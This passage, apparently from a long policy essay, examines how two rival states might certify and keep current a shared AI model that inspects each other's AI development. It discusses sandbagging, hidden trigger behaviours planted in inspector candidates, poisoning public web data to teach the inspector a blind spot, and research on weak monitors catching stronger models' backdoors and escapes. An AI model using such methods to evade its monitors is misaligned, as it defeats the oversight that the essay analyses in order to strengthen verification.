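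If bulk distillation works, A is already losing part of its lead through its commercial products. W is then higher, and A can share a stronger inspector without adding to the transfer. B still gains more from holding the weights than from asking questions through false accounts, because A can't cut off access and B can retrain the model to answer what it used to refuse.

### Tools that measure a skill can also teach it

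An inspector brings test networks, hacking tools, prompts and fine-tuning recipes. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers could use an evaluation of offensive cyber ability to train the same ability into a model. A developer can have its model attack the agreed test network ten thousand times and reinforce whatever the network registers as a break-in. This training works better when the test detects successful attacks more accurately.

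Elicitation methods are useful to B for a similar reason. If a set of prompts and tools doubles a model's success rate, B can deploy its own models with them. Scher and Thiergart count evaluation prompts among the things an evaluator has to protect, as a developer protects its weights. A could keep the methods inside the sealed machine, but it would also have to erase everything they produced. If the inspector fine-tunes a copy of B's model to bring out a hidden skill, and B recovers the copy, B has the improved model without needing to know the method.

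RAND adds that research into how models work internally, which developers pursue mainly for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss incident reporting and risk management. An inspection agreement can't follow that advice, because testing the models requires technical cooperation.

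The same commentary includes a precedent for sharing anyway. During the Cold War, the United States shared the technology of permissive action links, which guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, because safer Soviet weapons made Americans safer too. It refused to share it with Pakistan, partly because it feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Some of an inspector's tools might be worth sharing for the same reason. A may want B to have a method for finding hidden behaviours, which could help B control its own models, but sharing a set of hacking exercises would be harder to justify.

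### What the criteria reveal

Suppose A's developers have found an unpublished training method that sharply improves hacking ability, and A wants the agreement to forbid it. To propose the ban, A has to describe the method. B then knows that the method exists and that A's experts think it works.

Giving the list only to the inspector doesn't fully solve this. In the design by Shumailov and colleagues, both parties approve the prompt, so B could read the list there. If A hid the list, B could still work out what is on it by experiment. If exactly one of a thousand candidate methods were forbidden, B could submit a training record that used half of them, see whether the inspector objected, and keep halving the remaining candidates. Ten verdicts would be enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In real inspections, each objection would count as a violation, which should deter B. But if B had its own copy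 of the inspector with the list inside, it could run all ten trials privately.

The states can avoid much of this disclosure by limiting results rather than methods. A ceiling on successful break-ins reveals almost nothing, since everyone knows that hacking is dangerous. Bans on methods are sometimes easier to enforce, because the inspector can look for the method in the training record without measuring the finished model's ability, but they reveal which methods A fears.

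### Publishing the research instead

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, deliberately accepts most of this transfer. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and let each other and the public see nearly all frontier research. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview that one aim is to let other companies and countries catch up (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

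The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would open code, algorithms and experiments but keep weights, activations and some of the data secret inside guarded data centres. It would cap the centres' outgoing traffic at about one megabyte a second. The cap alone would not prevent theft. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters took up one byte, a thief could send out the whole model in 32 days. The plan would also copy all outgoing traffic to a public database, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

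The supplement estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this scheme. About 47% would leak if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and about 14% if neither they nor the auditors could leave or communicate with the outside. The authors call these very rough guesses and say they are not security experts. Much of the difference between the last two figures comes from people remembering algorithms. An AI inspector that the states wipe after each job could replace some of the auditors and would not need to be confined.

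Plan A would also make the no-transfer constraint less limiting, because an inspector at B's level would move closer to the frontier as B caught up. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models. That would cut off the easiest supply of new shared inspectors. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work without the ban.

The main political objection is that Washington would refuse. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States is least likely to grant the terms that would attract China, which are access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In his view, better verification can't fix this because it doesn't change how the deal divides the benefits.

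Good evidence supports his reading of Washington. The authors themselves expect leading AI companies and much of the executive branch to oppose full transparency. Anthropic has argued that the United States should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants joint work with China on verification, also recommends extending the American lead and countering distillation. An evaluator at METR, which tests frontier models, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that full transparency sounded "really nice" but would nearly wipe out the companies' intellectual property and give up much of the country's lead. The evaluator expects a more limited regime of third-party audits.

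Kokotajlo argues that the leader has its own reasons to want a deal. He compares it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which a leading power also restrained itself. He thinks the case is stronger for AI, because a country's own AI systems could turn on it, or a small group could use them to seize power at home. In the reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the plan's authors added that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want an agreement, so American interest becomes more plausible as China closes the gap. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's authors still put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20%.

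*AI 2040 Plan A* explains why an American president might want to slow down, but it is less convincing on why he should publish the algorithms. A slowdown with confidential inspections would reduce the same dangers and reveal less of the research. The paper argues that public scrutiny would catch mistakes that a few auditors would miss. But a government that later regretted publishing could not take the research back, as one reader objected in the comments. Another reader feared that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous.

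A shared inspector is a much smaller concession. If it moves B ahead by three months, B would have reached that level three months later anyway, although B might use the extra time to speed up its own research. According to RAND, a technical lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. A will therefore probably want more in return for a stronger inspector as progress accelerates, although B would then need that inspector more.

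## How far an agreed inspector falls behind during certification and use

Any inspector that A and B choose will be older by the time it starts work, because neither state will rely on it until certification, in which both examine it and agree to rely on it. After that, they have to leave the model unchanged, since they wouldn't have examined an altered version. Frontier systems keep improving during certification and for as long as the inspector stays in service.

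### What the examination involves

A and B first have to choose a model, probably an open-weight one. They could benchmark a dozen candidates in a few weeks, but it is hard to predict how long they would negotiate if each state suspects the other's preferred model.

The states would then want to know how the developer trained the model. If they have the full training record, they can repeat parts of the training and check the results against the saved checkpoints. Baker and colleagues list this among their verification methods but note that researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool it. The time needed depends on how much the states repeat. Suppose training lasted 90 days, the record splits it into 1,000 equal segments, and the developer secretly altered five of them. Repeating ten random segments takes less than a day on the original hardware but has only a 5% chance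 of including an altered one. For a 95% chance, the states must repeat about 450 segments, which takes about 40 days. If a developer publishes its weights but keeps its data private, the states cannot repeat any of the training.

A search for hidden behaviour could go on indefinitely. If a password of 12 random letters and digits triggers the behaviour, trying all of the roughly 3 × 10²¹ possibilities at a million a second would take about 100 million years. Studying the weights or fine-tuning the model may reveal the behaviour much sooner, but neither method can yet show that a model has none. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a similar limit for audits of AI companies. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. The states would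 have to decide in advance how many months to spend searching.

Testing whether B could mislead the inspector is easier to schedule. If 300 independent attempts of one kind all fail, the states can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. At the speed of Rowstron's audits, 300 attempts would take one machine 4 to 18 days. The result covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and B's engineers can keep inventing new ones after the test ends.

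Freezing the inspector's version takes only minutes, because it just requires computing a fingerprint of the weights, prompt, tools and settings. The states also have to agree when to replace the inspector, either on a fixed date or once the gap reaches a certain size. No technical method can determine how large a gap they should accept.

In these examples, repeating the training and running the attack trials take about two months. The 12-month certification period is an assumption that leaves room for negotiation and a search of several months.

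### Sixteen months behind on the first day

The inspector's lag after t months of service is s + c + t, where s is its lag when the states chose it and c is how long certification took. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes that the inspector was 4 months behind when chosen and that the frontier gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Certification | Service | Lag at start of service | Lag at end of service |
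|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 16 months (20 points) | 40 months (50 points) |
| 12 months | 6 months | 16 months (20 points) | 22 months (about 28 points) |
| 3 months | 6 months | 7 months (about 9 points) | 13 months (about 16 points) |
| 12 months | 60 months | 16 months (20 points) | 76 months (95 points) |

Real models give a sense of these distances. Epoch AI's tables, which differ slightly between editions, put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. In the first row, the inspector would start work slightly more than 17 points behind the frontier, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. By the end it would be 50 points behind, more than the 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the lower of Epoch AI's estimates, the inspector would be about 19 points behind at the start and 47 at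 the end.

The agreement itself might slow the rate at which the inspector falls behind. If every developer obeys the limit on hacking, models stop improving at hacking once they reach it, and the inspector stops falling further behind in that skill. But the agreement doesn't limit other abilities, so a developer that breaks the rules in the inspector's third year would have a much better general model to help it hide the violation.

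### Agreed tests age as well

The states would need one set of tests to decide whether a candidate inspector is good enough and another for the inspector to run on new models. Both sets can go out of date faster than the inspector does.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed. According to Epoch AI, the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If A and B had written the original problems into a treaty, they would have had to reopen the treaty to fix them.

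ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, went out of date even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 and 30% in July. On a single day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working memory. If a treaty named only the test and a pass mark, the parties could dispute which software to use.

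A test the states agreed on at the start of a 12-month certification could therefore be nearly useless by the inspector's first day of service. If every serious candidate scores close to 100%, the states can no longer use the scores to choose between them or to judge whether one could cope with a newer model.

Saturation matters less for a fixed limit. If the agreement forbids models that can break into one particular network, a model that always succeeds is over the limit. But the network represents real ones, and as real defences improve, success against an old network becomes weaker evidence of danger. The states could write new tests every year, with each side contributing half and committing to a fingerprint of its questions in advance. Each developer would then have to prepare for questions it hadn't seen, though a government could leak its half to its own companies.

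### How arms inspectors approve equipment

International inspectors already need the inspected states' consent to the tools they bring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has often waited years for new equipment. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, a conference abstract by Hadfi and IAEA colleagues (2014), says that the IAEA spent more than five years developing a new surveillance camera with other inspectorates, national support programmes and commercial suppliers. Replacing over 1,200 installed cameras would take another four to five years, so the last site would receive its new camera at least nine years after development began.

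*Developing equipment for safeguards use by the IAEA*, a survey from the early 1980s, found that new equipment often took "a surprisingly long time" to reach routine use. Field tests that included all interested parties, and technical support during purchasing, helped most. Equipment also stays in use for a long time. The IAEA relied on one portable gamma-ray analyser for about 15 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

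An AI inspector avoids part of this delay because copying a model to a thousand sites takes hours rather than years. But it can't stay in service for nearly as long as a gamma-ray detector, which can remain useful after 15 years because uranium still gives off the same radiation.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can change individual items on its list of approved inspection equipment faster than it can revise the whole list. Its member states adopted the first list in May 1997, and by October 1998 its staff had identified a need for changes, according to the OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998). In April 2008 the members asked for a review of the list, and they adopted the new version more than two and a half years later, on 30 November 2010. They had approved changes to some individual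 items in the meantime.

The new list, the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), includes duct tape, a sun hat and a miner's lamp. The staff had submitted all three for approval in April 1999, more than eleven years earlier. Inspectors needed the tape to seal their protective suits. Duct tape is easy to evaluate, so the delay presumably came from the approval process rather than technical difficulty.

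The faster procedure works because the 2010 decision approved technical specifications as well as types of equipment. In April 2026, the staff announced four new items that met those specifications and said they intended to start using them 30 days later. The OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026) lists a magnifying glass, a bag, a head torch and an Apple AirTag, which comes under the existing entry for satellite positioning equipment. Member states can examine the items first, and if the staff refuse a state access to an item, that state may ban it from its territory.

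A and B could likewise approve a specification for inspectors, so that a new model that met it could start work within weeks. The specification would be hard to write because there is no measurement of how well an inspector finds hidden hacking ability comparable to measuring the brightness of a head torch. The states could set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-alarm rate on an agreed set of cases, but those cases would become outdated, as any test does.

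### What happens to certified software

Computer security products are closer to an AI inspector because the threats they face also change. Under the Common Criteria, an international set of security requirements, a laboratory tests a product and a government body certifies it. As of July 2025, 35 countries belonged to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates.

In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that agencies often had only older certified versions to choose from, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006). A director at the network equipment company Cisco said certification commonly took 10 to 18 months and should ideally take no more than six. The 10-to-18-month figure is twenty years old and comes from a vendor with an interest in faster approval, but the range includes the 12 months assumed for the inspector. Unlike these vendors' products, the inspector would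 also have to satisfy two hostile governments.

A more recent case shows that a certificate can be out of date when it is issued. *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), a report by the US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General, examined two security products made by Ivanti. The laboratory searched public records for known flaws in early October 2023 and finished its reports in December. Ivanti disclosed four flaws in January 2024, and the laboratory searched again and did limited retesting on 6 February. Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw on 8 February, and the US certification body approved both products on 23 February. Its officials said they hadn't known about the fifth flaw.

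Withdrawing the certificates took even longer. The auditors told the certification body about the problem in May 2024, but both products were still on its list in July 2025. Officials said they had no policy for removing a certified product, although their own manual let the director withdraw a certificate. The body later reported removing the products, but the auditors found newer versions of both still listed.

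The certificate also covered less than a buyer might have assumed. Ivanti sold one of the products as a virtual private network, which gives users a secure connection to a distant network, but had it tested as a general network device, so the test left out its main function. The certification body has since changed the rule that allowed this, but A and B could make the same mistake with an inspector. If the inspector's developer helped choose the tests, the developer could favour reading code and answering questions over the harder task of finding something another developer had hidden.

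Common Criteria certificates also last a long time by the standards of AI. The US body reviews them after two years, according to Apple's *Common Criteria (CC) certification status information*. The European Union allows up to five years, or longer with a national authority's permission, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *EUCC*. The last row of the table shows how far an inspector would fall behind in five years.

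### Approving changes without starting again

The European scheme is designed to avoid repeating the whole examination whenever a product changes. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a minor change needs only maintenance, while a major one, which may weaken the assurance behind the certificate, needs a new evaluation. Fixing an exploitable flaw can count as a major change, as can several minor changes with a large combined effect. An unchanged product may also need reassessment if the threats it faces change, and a failed reassessment ends the certificate.

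That last rule suits an AI inspector, because its certificate could lose its value even if nobody changes the model. The division between minor and major changes is a poorer fit. Engineers can often trace which functions a software change affects, but even a short fine-tuning run can give a model a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A and B would probably have to treat every change to the weights as major. They might allow small changes to the search tools or the prompt, though one added line in a prompt could make the inspector skip a folder.

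The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get some changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

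The states might agree to retrain the inspector every six months on new examples of concealed hacking data, and to accept the result if its sensitivity rises and its false-alarm rate doesn't. This would keep the inspector's knowledge of hacking more current, but it would still be an old model. The result also depends on who supplies the examples. B could contribute thousands of genuine examples and a few that train the inspector to ignore a particular file format, and the agreed tests would miss this unless they happened to include that format.

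### Starting the next certification early

The states can start examining the next inspector before the current one retires. If they start on a new candidate every three months and each takes 12 months to certify, four are always under examination and the lag stays between 16 and 19 months. Because each model still spends a year in certification, the lag can drop below 16 months only if the states shorten the examination or choose a newer model to begin with.

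Replacing the inspector more often gives an attacker more chances to compromise it. Suppose a developer in A plants a hidden behaviour in every candidate, and certification misses it 5% of the time. Over six years, replacing the inspector every two years requires three certifications and gives a 14% chance that at least one compromised model passes. Replacing it every three months requires 24 certifications and raises that chance to 71%. The expected time with a compromised inspector is 3.6 months in both cases, because inspectors that are replaced more often each serve for less time. But if A needs only a single opening to deploy a forbidden model, the faster schedule is much better for A.

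B could also manipulate the choice of candidates by objecting to the strongest models on grounds that sound reasonable and quickly accepting the weaker ones. It receives every candidate's weights a year before service begins, so it would have that year to rehearse against each new inspector.

### Certifying how the inspector is trained

The states could approve a training process instead of a finished model. They would agree on the code, the data sources and the procedure, train a new inspector together at regular intervals, and examine each one for only a few weeks. This resembles the OPCW's approval of specifications. If it worked, it could bring the lag close to the one in the third row of the table.

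Engineers are starting to build tools for checking such a process. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo says these tools could help prove, among other things, that training is following agreed code and data. Amodo is building a pilot system that checks a computer's work by repeating it. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Both projects are pilots on racks of servers, and neither checks a full frontier training run.

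The process would still go out of date, because frontier systems improve through new training methods as well as more computing power and fresh data, and A has reasons to keep its own methods secret. The new data would be the easiest place to cheat, since each training run would need text that neither state had fully examined. If B expects the process to collect text from the public internet, it can publish pages designed to teach the inspector a hidden behaviour and wait for the next run to pick them up.

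### Short expiry dates

An expiry date prevents an old inspector from staying in service through neglect, as the Ivanti products did. Brundage and colleagues go further. They say changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and propose that a finding should lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. For an inspector, these assumptions might include that its gap to the frontier is below a set maximum and that there is no known way to fool it.

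But a party that wants fewer inspections could then make those assumptions fail. If B finds text that reliably fools the inspector, it can save the text for a future inspection, or publish it anonymously to get the inspector suspended the week before an inspection B wants to avoid. Similarly, if the certificate depends on the gap staying within a limit, A could end it by releasing a much better model.

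Expiry dates can also give a state a reason to delay certification. If inspections stop when a certificate runs out, B can delay the next certification and deploy its new model in the meantime. If the old inspector stays in service until both states approve another, the expiry date has little effect, and the side that prefers a weak inspector can block a stronger one. The states could agree that no one may deploy a new model without a valid inspector. A developer with a model ready to sell would then press its government to finish the certification, though a state that was behind might be happy to hold up everyone's deployments.

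### Keeping the old inspector as a cross-check

When a new inspector enters service, the states could keep the old one running beside it and investigate if either flags a system. Suppose the old model catches 50% of violations and the new one 80%, but A's developer has given the new one a hidden behaviour that makes it approve everything from A. The new model alone would catch none of A's violations, but the pair would still catch half. Running both would also produce more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 5% of compliant systems and their mistakes are independent, the pair wrongly flags almost 10%.

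The old model's 50% may not last, because both states have had its weights for years and can practice evading it. B could also learn what triggers the model's false alarms, put harmless examples of those triggers into every training record, and use the resulting disputes to argue for retiring the model.

The old inspector may be more useful for testing its replacement. The states can run the new model on every case in which the old one found a confirmed violation. A more capable model should rarely miss one of these, so a miss would give the states a reason to suspend it before it starts work. A developer that knew about this test could still evade it by limiting the hidden behaviour to violations that the old inspector was too weak to detect.

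## Whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one

However quickly A and B replace their inspector, an older model will have to judge newer ones. How much the inspector's age matters depends on whether it has an answer key, can check a proof or calculation that B supplies, or has to assess the evidence using only its own knowledge.

### Marking, checking and assessing

Marking against an answer key takes very little ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash only 12.5%. But an answer is correct only if it exactly matches a stored grid, so Flash, or even a very short program, could use the stored grids to mark Pro's answers without solving the puzzles. The test network in A and B's agreement works like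 an answer key because it registers break-ins automatically.

The capability gap still matters before marking begins, because a weaker inspector may not notice that B's model is failing tasks on purpose (sandbagging) and will then correctly mark those tasks as failed.

Checking takes more ability than marking, but much less than doing the work. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes only one multiplication. Similarly, the inspector can repeat a stretch of training by following each step correctly, without knowing why B's engineers chose those settings. Language models can fail even at that, as the graph-colouring experiment showed, but a program can often do the checking for them. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models acting as safety monitors scored close to chance on a task that a 20-line program could solve.

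Checking helps A confirm a violation more than it helps B prove its innocence. A working break-in proves that B's model can hack, but there is no comparably short proof that it can't, or that a huge training set contains no disguised attacks. A valid proof can also leave out important facts. B could correctly show that a set of files produces a checkpoint without mentioning that it later trained the model on other files.

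Suppose the inspector opens a 4,000-line script that B calls a backup tool and has to decide whether it is really an attack. Unlike in the other cases, the inspector has no key or proof to check against, so it can only compare the script with its own understanding of what attacks look like. If B's model wrote the script using a technique the inspector has never seen, the inspector may see nothing wrong. The capability gap matters most in this case because the judgment depends on the inspector's own ability.

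A and B can sometimes run the script on the test network and check the results instead of having to judge the script itself. But this works only if the script behaves the same way there as it would elsewhere, and B could write it to wait for a signal before behaving differently.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's judgements

Researchers at OpenAI tested whether a weak model's flawed judgements could still be useful to a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave them an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

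gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the small teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as able as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% after Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the gap was small, but almost nothing when they learned from the weakest teachers.

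The worst results came from predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This is also the task most like an inspector's assessments, because it has no exact rule for the right answer.

A and B could use the same method to build a better inspector. Their certified model would label scripts as attacks or maintenance code, then they would train a newer, stronger model on those labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, traced the main limits of such training to the weak model and the training objective, so the old inspector's quality would still matter. The states would also have to trust the new model. Burns and colleagues used models that nobody had trained to hide anything, but a model with a secret behaviour could learn all the labels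 and still keep it.

The student can also learn its teacher's systematic errors. When the gap was large, the students' accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they began to copy the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones. Even so, if the old inspector always accepted one of B's disguises, a new inspector trained on its labels would learn to accept that disguise too.

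### Debates before a weak judge

In a debate, two stronger models argue for opposite answers and a weaker model judges between them. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it when an opponent points it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, tested this mainly on questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that had passed an automatic check. Judges did better with debate than with no help or with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

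However, those judges lacked the text, while an inspector with B's full training record lacks only the ability to understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

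Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the lone advocate had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate usually helped the judge, though giving the judge the text helped more. When the judge had everything the debaters had, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest judge, the small open-weight model Gemma 7B, did worse. For inspections, this means the agreement should let the inspector read B's records directly, since hearing B's model and an opponent argue about them is a poor substitute.

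The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues are more encouraging for an inspector that can already see the evidence. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The experiments used 976 programming problems as well as the 120 puzzles. Each judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would do badly.

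The experiment used five pairs of debater and judge. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing.

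Elasky and colleagues think the critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critique. This pattern is plausible but not established, since there were only five pairs. The tests were also limited to answers that a program could verify and critics that had no reason to mislead anyone.

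Even so, the result suggests a role for A's secret frontier model. B would never accept that model's verdict, but might accept its criticism if the shared inspector made the decision. A's model could point to line 2,210 of the backup script and explain how it opens a connection to another machine, and the shared inspector would only have to check that line. A false accusation would fail unless it also fooled the inspector. A's weights would still have to sit in the same place as B's files, which creates security problems.

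According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such methods in production.

### How often a weaker guard wins

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight success changes with the capability gap. They had models play four games in which an attacker tries to get past a guard. They gave each model one Elo rating as an attacker and another as a guard, then fitted lines relating these to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The table gives their estimates for a guard whose general rating is 400 points below the attacker's.

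| Game | The guard's job | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure, though much higher, isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%, while random play almost never wins the other games.

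Backdoor Code is the game closest to an inspection. The attacker alters a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong result for one input the attacker chooses. The guard then reads the program and decides whether it is suspicious. In the games the models played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. The estimate that a guard wins 10% of the time is hard to reconcile with this result, unless it applies to wider gaps or stronger attackers than those tested. The estimate is probably an extrapolation and may be too pessimistic.

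Stronger attackers also won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The working ones fooled guards no more often than those of weaker attackers. This advantage may matter less in an inspection, because B's engineers can test a backdoor before they submit it and would submit only working ones anyway. But these backdoors were in single programs, and people could often spot the tricks at once. A real developer could spread a trick over hundreds of files, where a stronger model might have a bigger advantage.

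The effect of the gap depends on how much general ability matters to the task. Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able to play at all, then rises steadily with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps. They confirmed this shape in a simple counting game that has a perfect strategy. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal general ability, and each gains only a quarter of a point of game skill per point of general ability, a 400-point gap in general ability becomes a 100-point gap in the game, and the weaker guard wins 36% of the time instead of 9%. Skill at grading against an answer key probably levels off early, so a stronger opponent would make no difference once the inspector is good enough.

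The estimates in the table are also based on the best possible use of intermediate models. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, and every step has to succeed. A and B would do something similar if they used each inspector to help vet the next. In an even game with a 400-point gap, a guard has a 9% chance of winning directly. With one model halfway between them, each step has a 24% chance of success, and both succeed 6% of the time. If the game itself gives the guard a 400-point advantage, the direct chance is 50%, and the intermediate model raises it to 58%. Intermediate models therefore help only when the task already favours the inspector.

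### Models that share mistakes

A judge can be too lenient with a model whose mistakes resemble its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Across 8,707 difficult questions, judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble one another, but the bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged that a much smaller Qwen model got 71% right and that Llama 3.1 70B got 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

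The bias also appeared between models from different companies, so A and B couldn't avoid it by choosing an inspector that B's developers hadn't made. They would have to compare the mistakes that the inspector and the inspected system make.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study found correlations rather than causes. It also used multiple-choice tests, so nobody knows whether models also miss the same hidden violations. If they do, a more capable inspector could be more likely to share the blind spots of the systems it examines.

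### When disagreement counts as failure

With no answer key, an inspector could compare B's model with several others and treat the odd one out as wrong. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build an auditor called AuditDM, a small model trained to invent questions about images and sometimes alter the images. They rewarded it whenever the target model disagreed with a group of reference models that agreed among themselves.

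In 20,000 attempts to expose an error in a three-billion-parameter model, the trained auditor succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 21% for the same system without the training. Liu and colleagues also examined 1,000 disagreements by hand. They found that 81.3% were real failures by the target, 11.5% came from ambiguous questions and 7.2% came from questions that nobody could answer from the image. These categories cover all 1,000 cases, so the researchers found none where the target was simply right and the other models wrong.

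Liu and colleagues state that the method assumes such cases are rare. That assumption is reasonable when the reference models are at least as good as the target, but an inspector weaker than B's model would not meet that condition. On yes-or-no questions where mistakes are independent, about 79% of disagreements are real failures if the target is right 70% of the time and the group 90%, but only about 17% are if the target is right 95% of the time and the group 80%. In the other 83%, the target is right and the group is wrong.

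Training the auditor makes this worse, because it earns a reward for finding disagreements, whatever their cause. Against a stronger target, it would learn to find questions that all the reference models get wrong in the same way. It would then report B's model as weak in exactly the areas where that model is ahead, which is the most dangerous mistake when enforcing a limit on ability. Liu and colleagues tested no target clearly stronger than its reference models, so this prediction is based on the method's design rather than an experiment.

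The disagreements could still be useful if the inspector used them only to decide what to check. If B's model predicts that a piece of code will break into a server and all the reference models predict that it won't, the inspector can run the code and find out.

### Making up for poor eyesight with numbers

An inspector that misses most violations may still catch a developer that commits many of them. Let p be the fraction of B's records that break a rule, s the inspector's sensitivity and n the number of records it picks at random. Each record it picks has a chance of ps of being a violation that the inspector notices. The chance of noticing at least one is therefore

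1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The table shows what this requires if one record in a thousand is a violation and the inspector wrongly flags 0.1% of compliant records.

| Sensitivity | Records needed for a 90% chance of detection | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 2,300 | about 2 |
| 10% | about 23,000 | about 23 |
| 1% | about 230,000 | about 230 |
| 0% | no number is enough | – |

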